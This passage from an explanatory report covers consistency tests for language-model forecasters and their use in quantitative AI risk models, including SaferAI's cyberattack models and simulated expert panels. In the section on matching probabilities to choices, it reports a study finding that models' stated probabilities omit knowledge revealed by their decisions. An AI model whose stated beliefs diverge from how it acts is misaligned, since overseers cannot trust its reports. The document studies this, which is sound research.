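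### Checks that need no outcomes

Some faults are visible before any question resolves. The probabilities of an event and its complement must add up to 100%, exceeding a higher threshold can't be more likely than exceeding a lower one, and two wordings of the same question should get the same answer.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) ran these three checks on three models, with ten scenarios per check based on ForecastBench questions. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the models failed more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and check. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. It also gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. When the earlier questions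 and answers stayed in the same chat, Gemini's failure rate fell to 10%, and Gemma 4 31B failed only one of 30 scenarios.

The failure rates somewhat overstate the problem, because a mismatch of one point counted as a failure and random variation between runs can cause a mismatch that small. Also, at least one pair of wordings was not equivalent, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

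The size of a mismatch is more informative than the failure rate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures it by how much the score is certain to improve when the answers are made consistent. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by September 2026 and an 88% chance that it wouldn't, which implies 12%. The logarithmic pool of 35% and 12% is 21%. Changing the two answers to 21% and 79% improves their combined log score by 0.079 whether or not a blockade or quarantine happens. For the election answers, the certain gain is only 0.0025.

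Even so, the pooled answer may not beat the better of the two originals. If 12% was right, moving it to 21% makes that forecast worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) warns that simple repairs can make one forecast more accurate and another less accurate, and argues that a repair should use the evidence and reasoning behind each number.

Checks that don't use outcomes can reveal differences between forecasters that accuracy scores miss. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked, one question at a time, about 14 events for the next day, such as a return in a certain band. They measured the profit per dollar staked that someone could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. One model gave 40% and 38.3% to two neighboring bands but 81.7% to the two together. Betting a third of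 a dollar on each of the three guarantees a profit of 1.1 cents.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The profit measure distinguished 101 of the 105 pairs of models, and the Brier score distinguished only 32. The two rankings mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.91), and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites earlier work that also found that consistency predicts accuracy. But more capable models may be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlation doesn't show that a format which makes one model more consistent also makes it more accurate.

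Andrews and Sarkar also varied the prompts they gave GPT-OSS-120B. Putting all 14 events in one request almost eliminated the inconsistency. The inconsistency increased when they told the model to start from the frequencies in past returns, and also when they added an irrelevant note that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Averaging repeated answers helped little, because 95% of the answers were identical across five runs.

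These checks can't fairly rank every pair of formats, because bins that must add up to 100% and quantiles that must rise will pass however bad the forecast is. A more useful check compares a model's answers across formats. If a model's p75 for the price of gasoline is $4.15, it should give about a 25% chance of a higher price when asked directly in a new session. An answer of 40% would show that at least one of the formats distorts its forecast, though not which one.

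Splitting one question among several models causes the same problem on a larger scale. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) lists cases in which different models each estimated the probability of one outcome. The three probabilities added up to 1.34 for the party of New York's next governor and to 0.71 for the number of international health emergencies declared in 2026.

### Matching probabilities to choices

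A model's stated probability should also be consistent with its decisions. Smolin and Wilder collected 16 answers per case: one numerical probability, two ratings on five-point scales and 13 yes/no decisions, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Some of the decisions were the same problem put in three ways. For example, acting when the chance exceeds 20% is equivalent to treating a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, and to taking a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1.

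For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. It predicted the weaker models' choices much less well. These models also acted at different probabilities in the three versions, and often needed a higher probability before betting.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test on four diagnostic tasks. If a model's stated probability contains everything it knows, also knowing its decision shouldn't improve predictions of the true diagnosis. The decision improved them in all 16 combinations of model and task, so the stated probabilities left out some of what the models knew. Adding the decision reduced prediction error by an average of 5% to 6% for the two GPT-5 settings and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The decisions clearly tracked the stated probability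 in 9 combinations and clearly didn't in one.

An analyst could run the same tests on each format and prefer the one whose answers best predict the model's decisions. Neither study did this, and a good match would not prove accuracy, because the model's answers and decisions could both be wrong.

### How a careful test can still mislead

**Leaked answers.** Tests on past questions are quick, but the model may know or be able to infer the outcome. Paleka and colleagues found that for at least 3.8% of the questions in one set and 10% in another, knowing that the question had already resolved was enough to determine the answer. Search tools can also leak answers, as when a search limited to January through September 2024 returned a page about a Nobel Prize announced that October. Leaks favor whichever format allows the most extreme answer. On a leaked question, 99.9% has a log score 0.05 better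 than 95%. Testing on questions that are still open avoids the problem.

**Wrong outcomes.** Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% when a program determines how questions resolved. Suppose 3% of outcomes are wrong and an event's true chance is 0.1%. A forecast of 0.1% then has an expected log score of −0.21, while a forecast of 5% has a better score of −0.14. A coarse scale with a minimum of 5% would therefore appear better than a fine one that allows the correct forecast of 0.1%.

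A comparison is unfair if the prompt was tuned for only one of the formats. Developers have refined their percentage prompts for years, so a new format tested with a hasty prompt will probably lose. Each format should get the same number of attempts at a good prompt and its own recalibration fit, all on questions that the final test doesn't use. The effect of a prompt's wording can also be mistaken for the effect of the format. In Schoenegger and colleagues' second round of tests, a superforecaster's prompt based on conditional odds ratios worsened the Brier score by 0.023, the only effect that was significant after correction for multiple tests. But the prompt changed how the models reasoned, so the result is not evidence against odds as an answer format.

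In Merrill and colleagues' tests, more capable models did worse on CRPS because of enormous misses that barely affect Brier scores, so a comparison of numerical formats should include CRPS. A few hundred ordinary questions are almost useless for testing formats meant for rare events, and risks with known frequencies are a more practical test.

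## Using machine forecasts in risk assessment

A quantitative risk assessment splits a possible harm into parts that someone can estimate, then multiplies the estimates. The EU's code of practice asks developers of the most advanced AI models to assess risks with "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code doesn't define these methods. A single assessment can need thousands of estimates, so researchers have begun to use language models for some of them. Multiplying the estimates also multiplies any errors that the answer format causes.

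### From step probabilities to a yearly loss

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, in a project led by the research organization SaferAI. All nine have the same form:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

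An attempt succeeds only if every step succeeds, such as entering a network, gaining administrator rights and encrypting the files. The chance of success is therefore the product of the step probabilities, each estimated assuming that the step before it succeeded.

Suppose 20 groups each make 50 attempts a year at an attack that would cause $10 billion of damage. The attack has three steps, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The table shows how the result changes when the answer scale changes the step probabilities.

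| What the scale records for each step | Chance per attempt | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (correct) | 1 in a billion | $10,000 |
| 1%, the lowest whole number above zero | 1 in a million | $10 million |
| 2%, a typical lower cap | 8 in a million | $80 million |
| 0% for any one step | 0 | $0 |

Reporting 1% instead of 0.1% for each of three steps makes each step ten times too likely and their product a thousand times too high. The error grows this much because the scale biases every step upward. If each tenfold error were equally likely to be upward or downward, the errors would usually partly cancel, and three times out of four the product would be wrong by a factor of only 10.

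Rounding a step's probability to zero causes the opposite error, because one zero makes the whole estimate zero, however likely the other steps are. Later multiplication cannot reveal the mistake.

Capping high forecasts also makes their product too low. The SaferAI models take their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. If an attack needs all 14 and each works 99.9% of the time, the attack succeeds 98.6% of the time. Capping every forecast at 95% would lower that to 49%. To save their experts' time, Murray and colleagues made a related compromise and did not ask how AI would change any step that already had at least an 85% chance of success. If AI raised three such steps from 85% to nearly 100%, the model would leave out a 1.6-fold increase in risk.

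A floor can also hide the benefit of a safeguard. In the example, a safeguard that cuts the probability of one step from 0.1% to 0.01% reduces the expected damage by 90%. On a scale that starts at 1%, the answer for that step would be 1% with or without the safeguard, so the safeguard would appear to have no effect.

Whole-number percentages are too coarse for some published risk estimates that governments might use. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical abilities. That is a fivefold increase, from 300 to 1,500 expected deaths a year. If the experts had been limited to whole-number percentages, 0.3% would have become 0% or 1%, and the increase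 would have looked infinite or at most twofold.

### How SaferAI simulated its experts

Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts about one of their nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. The experts imagined that attackers could use an AI capable of solving a particular benchmark task, then estimated ten factors for each of five levels of AI ability. Each expert gave all 50 sets of answers before a group discussion and again after it.

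Each expert gave four answers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. Stating the confidence avoids the problem of a "plausible range" with no probability attached. The researchers then fitted a curve to each set of answers. A program drew a value for each factor from one expert's curves, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times with the experts chosen at random.

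For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered in place of the experts, as five invented specialists such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. It also answered the ransomware questions, so its estimates could be compared with those of people. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and always within 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%.

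The disagreement over quantities also affected the estimates of total risk. People's estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's. Errors in the probabilities could hardly have caused this gap, since even six steps with probabilities that were each 6% too low would reduce the total by only 31%. But if the number of attackers and the number of attempts were both 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of eleven.

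The simulated experts' ranges were another source of trouble. For quantities, the researchers fitted a PERT distribution, a curve with a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b, whose mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6.

Suppose an estimate from historical data is 10 attackers, with limits of 5 and 100 and a mean of 24. A language model then estimates 12 attackers if they have AI, with limits of 8 and 16 and a mean of 12. The best guess has risen by a fifth, but the expected number of attackers has halved. Murray and colleagues think something like this contributed to an odd result in two of their nine scenarios, where estimated damage fell when attackers gained access to the AI of late 2025. The simulated experts also wrote that AI tools might slow skilled attackers down. Asking the same model for estimates with and without AI, in the same format, would make the comparison fairer.

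SaferAI tested its simulated experts in four ways before using them widely, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). The tests included checks of whether the estimated benefit to attackers rose with the difficulty of the benchmark task and whether the trends resembled those of human experts. None of the tests compared the estimates with real attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and think the results are more useful for setting priorities.

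### A second test with several models

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran a fuller version of the procedure that human panels follow. Five simulated experts gave estimates and reasons, a simulated mediator summarized them anonymously, and the experts then revised their answers.

The researchers first tested a simpler version, with one round of estimates and no discussion, on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for the mean of the other agents' scores. The panelists' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

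Comparisons with people are harder to interpret, because people disagree so much. A SaferAI pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), asked human experts how likely attackers were to succeed in developing malware with AI help. Its two human panels differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from one of these panels by 5.0 points and Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8, so both models were closer to that panel than the other human panel was. This is evidence that the models' answers are reasonable, but not that they are accurate.

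Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ransomware study. The models' probabilities were again close to the human ones, but their counts were again not. The table shows the median answers for the most capable AI, and the last column is the product of the two medians.

| Who answered | Attackers | Attempts per attacker per year | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values, without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
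| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

Replacing one model with the other changes this part of the risk estimate almost 19-fold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given lower estimates than the human experts and Claude Opus 4.1 gave far higher ones, so no general correction for machine estimates of counts would work. Both counts can grow by multiples, so an unlimited linear scale probably suits them badly, and upper quantiles for such quantities are often too high or too low. No one seems to have tested whether asking for the factor of increase ("how many times as many attackers?") would bring the models' estimates closer together.

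The wording of one question caused another large gap between the human and simulated experts. The experts' information sheet said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that the average payment is $550,000. The question asked for the average ransom but didn't make clear whether to count victims who pay nothing. The human experts started from $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from 30% of $550,000, which is $165,000. When the researchers limited the question to victims who pay, all the simulated experts started within 6% of $550,000. An analyst who multiplied the $165,000 by the payment rate would have counted that rate twice and put the average ransom at about $50,000.

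The panel's discussion made this error worse. One simulated expert from Claude Opus 4.1 had read the question correctly and answered $575,000, but it cut its answer to $275,000 after seeing that the others were much lower. Discussion also made the experts within a panel look more certain than they should. The average difference between personas running on the same model fell from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5, while the average difference between models running the same persona fell only from 4.8 to 4.4. The spread of first-round answers across several models is therefore a better guide to uncertainty than the final spread within one panel.

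The method did less well on a subject further from computing. In a 2019 study, 22 specialists gave the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for sea-level rise from melting ice sheets. For 2050, under strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. Nobody knows yet which median is closer. When Lorenz and Fritz added measurements made after the original study, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. Being able to update estimates this easily is an advantage over human panels, which take months to reconvene.

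### Multiply first or average first

When several experts estimate several steps, the order of the calculation matters. Suppose one expert gives each of three steps a 10% chance and another gives each a 1% chance.

| Method | Chance that all three steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Multiply each expert's steps, then average the two products | 0.050% |
| Average the two experts at each step, then multiply | 0.017% |
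| Logarithmic pool, in either order | about 0.003% |

Murray and colleagues' program takes all its values from one expert at a time, as in the first row. This is the better choice when experts disagree about how capable attackers are in general, because someone who is pessimistic about one step will usually be pessimistic about the others. Averaging the experts' values at each step gives a result that neither view supports. However, the first row's method lets one expert who carelessly gives high estimates dominate the result, so it helps to check how much the result depends on each expert.

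Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent. This assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Estimating the dependencies between parameters directly soon becomes impractical, because 5 parameters form 10 pairs and 10 parameters form 45. The experts at their workshop doubted that more detailed models are worth building with the data available and favored combining several weak sources to get at least the order of magnitude right.

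### The dispute over a survey question about 2030

Many risk models use estimates of how fast AI will progress, which often come from surveys of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs one such survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP, unrelated to Chen and colleagues' method of the same name for combining evidence). One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. FRI first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%.

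In a November 2025 forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a critic objected that the survey had no suitable answer for anyone who expected less progress than its slow scenario, and that such a high starting point might pull estimates upwards. One author of the FRI report replied, in a personal capacity, that panelists only had to choose the best-fitting scenario, so "slow" covers everything below it. The author added that more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

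The critic's point about the design is sound, though AI's rapid progress since then has weakened the complaint that the slow scenario was too fast. The inflation surveys described earlier found that people move their answers when the bins move, and the three scenarios are bins. Measuring the size of the effect would require a version of the question with a lower bottom option. The critic also cited a survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which asking about AI that can do all "occupations" instead of all "tasks" moved the median date by 69 years. The FRI author agreed that framing matters and said the panel was running its own tests of it.

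The other objection was about what the 23% means. FRI had not asked for the probability of rapid progress. The question was what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. A forecast of a vote share is not a probability, as these two invented experts show:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rapid progress | 10% | 25% |
| Share of the panel choosing "rapid" if it happens | 90% | 90% |
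| Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | 15% | 0% |
| Expected share choosing "rapid" | 22.5% | 22.5% |

Both experts would answer 22.5%, even though one thinks rapid progress is two and a half times as likely as the other does. The best single value also depends on the scoring rule. It is 22.5% for both experts under squared error, but under absolute error it is 15% for Expert A and 0% for Expert B.

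The critic compared the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a particular volcano has erupted. The critic argued that someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer 100%. That is right if forecasts are scored by absolute error. Under squared error the best answer is 51%, so the best forecast of the vote share equals the probability when everyone will agree about what happened. The two differ when the panel is likely to disagree, and a panel voting on "rapid" progress probably will.

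The FRI author defended the design by arguing that a later vote makes it possible to score the forecasts, and so to reward them. Without the vote, nobody can settle whether progress was "rapid". That justifies asking about the vote, but not reporting the result as the chance of rapid progress. FRI revised the text in December 2025 and now describes the 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. Asking for the probability that "rapid" gets the most votes would have produced a probability that could still be scored. A risk analyst should not use the 23% as the chance of rapid progress.

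### Does accuracy on ordinary questions carry over?

Machines now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions that resolve soon, but a risk model consists largely of other kinds of questions. The probability of each step is conditional on the step before it, and the effect of AI is conditional on what AI can do. Alexander reports that FRI tested models on conditional questions about a year before his November 2026 article, and that the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. They seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. The experts he interviewed expected gradual improvement, and FRI was preparing a benchmark to measure it. Until that benchmark has results, good scores on ForecastBench are weak evidence that a model can estimate the probabilities in a chain of conditional steps.

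Risk models also need causal answers, which are harder still. Alexander's example is a question about whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer might be yes only because a bad economy helps the opposition win. Questions about AI have the same problem. Respondents in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* roughly tripled their estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 when they assumed that a particular AI capability was widely available. The whole increase is the effect of the capability only if they held everything else fixed. If they also imagined better-funded criminals or weaker regulation, part of the increase is due to those changes.

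Alexander suggests that a machine could forecast every combination of the other important variables, which would be far too tedious for people. At least one company already does something similar, but nobody has published a test of how well it works. FRI uses its Freeciv games for such tests, because a program can reload a saved game, change one thing and measure the effect.

Forecasts of AI progress have a poor record. The 5% forecast for AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026 failed in September, when Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. A single miss would prove little, since one in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and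 found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, by a little.

Some forecasts overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of very fast progress and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. All these forecasts also depend on one underlying fact, the speed of AI progress, so many misses are weaker evidence of a general bias than the same number of unrelated misses would be. Even so, an analyst who multiplies a risk by a superforecaster's probability that some AI capability will arrive should also show the result for a probability several times higher.

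Accuracy on technical questions may not carry over to social ones. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews the earlier AI predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like* and concludes that the technical ones held up but most of the political and cultural ones failed. Risk models need both kinds of forecast, because they depend on social questions such as how many criminals will try an attack and how quickly companies and police will respond. Murray and colleagues left the defenders' response out of their models.

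### What to report beside the number

A reader can judge a risk estimate only if the analyst also reports the question, the scale, the method of combining forecasts and the result under a second answer format. The table gives invented entries for the three-step attack.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Of the attempts in 2027 that complete step 1, what share completes step 2, if attackers can use the best public AI model? (One such question for each step) |
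| Scale | Percentage with three decimals; lowest possible answer 0.001%; no caps and no replaced zeros |
| Combining | Three different models, ten separate answers each; steps multiplied within each model, then the three products averaged |
| Result | 1 in a billion per attempt, or $10,000 a year |
| Second format | "1 in X", in new sessions: 1 in 200 million, or $50,000 a year |

The analyst should give the question's full wording, including the condition, because the ransom example shows that a missing phrase can change an answer more than threefold. The analyst should also give the scale's lowest value, because without it a reader can't tell whether 1% is an estimate or just the smallest answer available. If simulated experts discussed the question, the analyst should include their first-round answers as well.

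It also helps to state the harm both as an expected yearly loss and as the chance of a loss above some limit. Murray and colleagues point out that rare catastrophes can make up much of an expected loss, and that decision-makers may care more about the chance of a catastrophe than about the expected loss.

How much a gap between the two formats matters depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues argue that two risk models can disagree about the size of a loss and still agree on which safeguard reduces it most. Likewise, if both formats rank the same safeguard first, the fivefold gap in the table doesn't affect the choice. The gap would matter to a regulator who had set a loss limit of $20,000 a year, because the attack's estimated loss is under the limit in one format and over it in the other.
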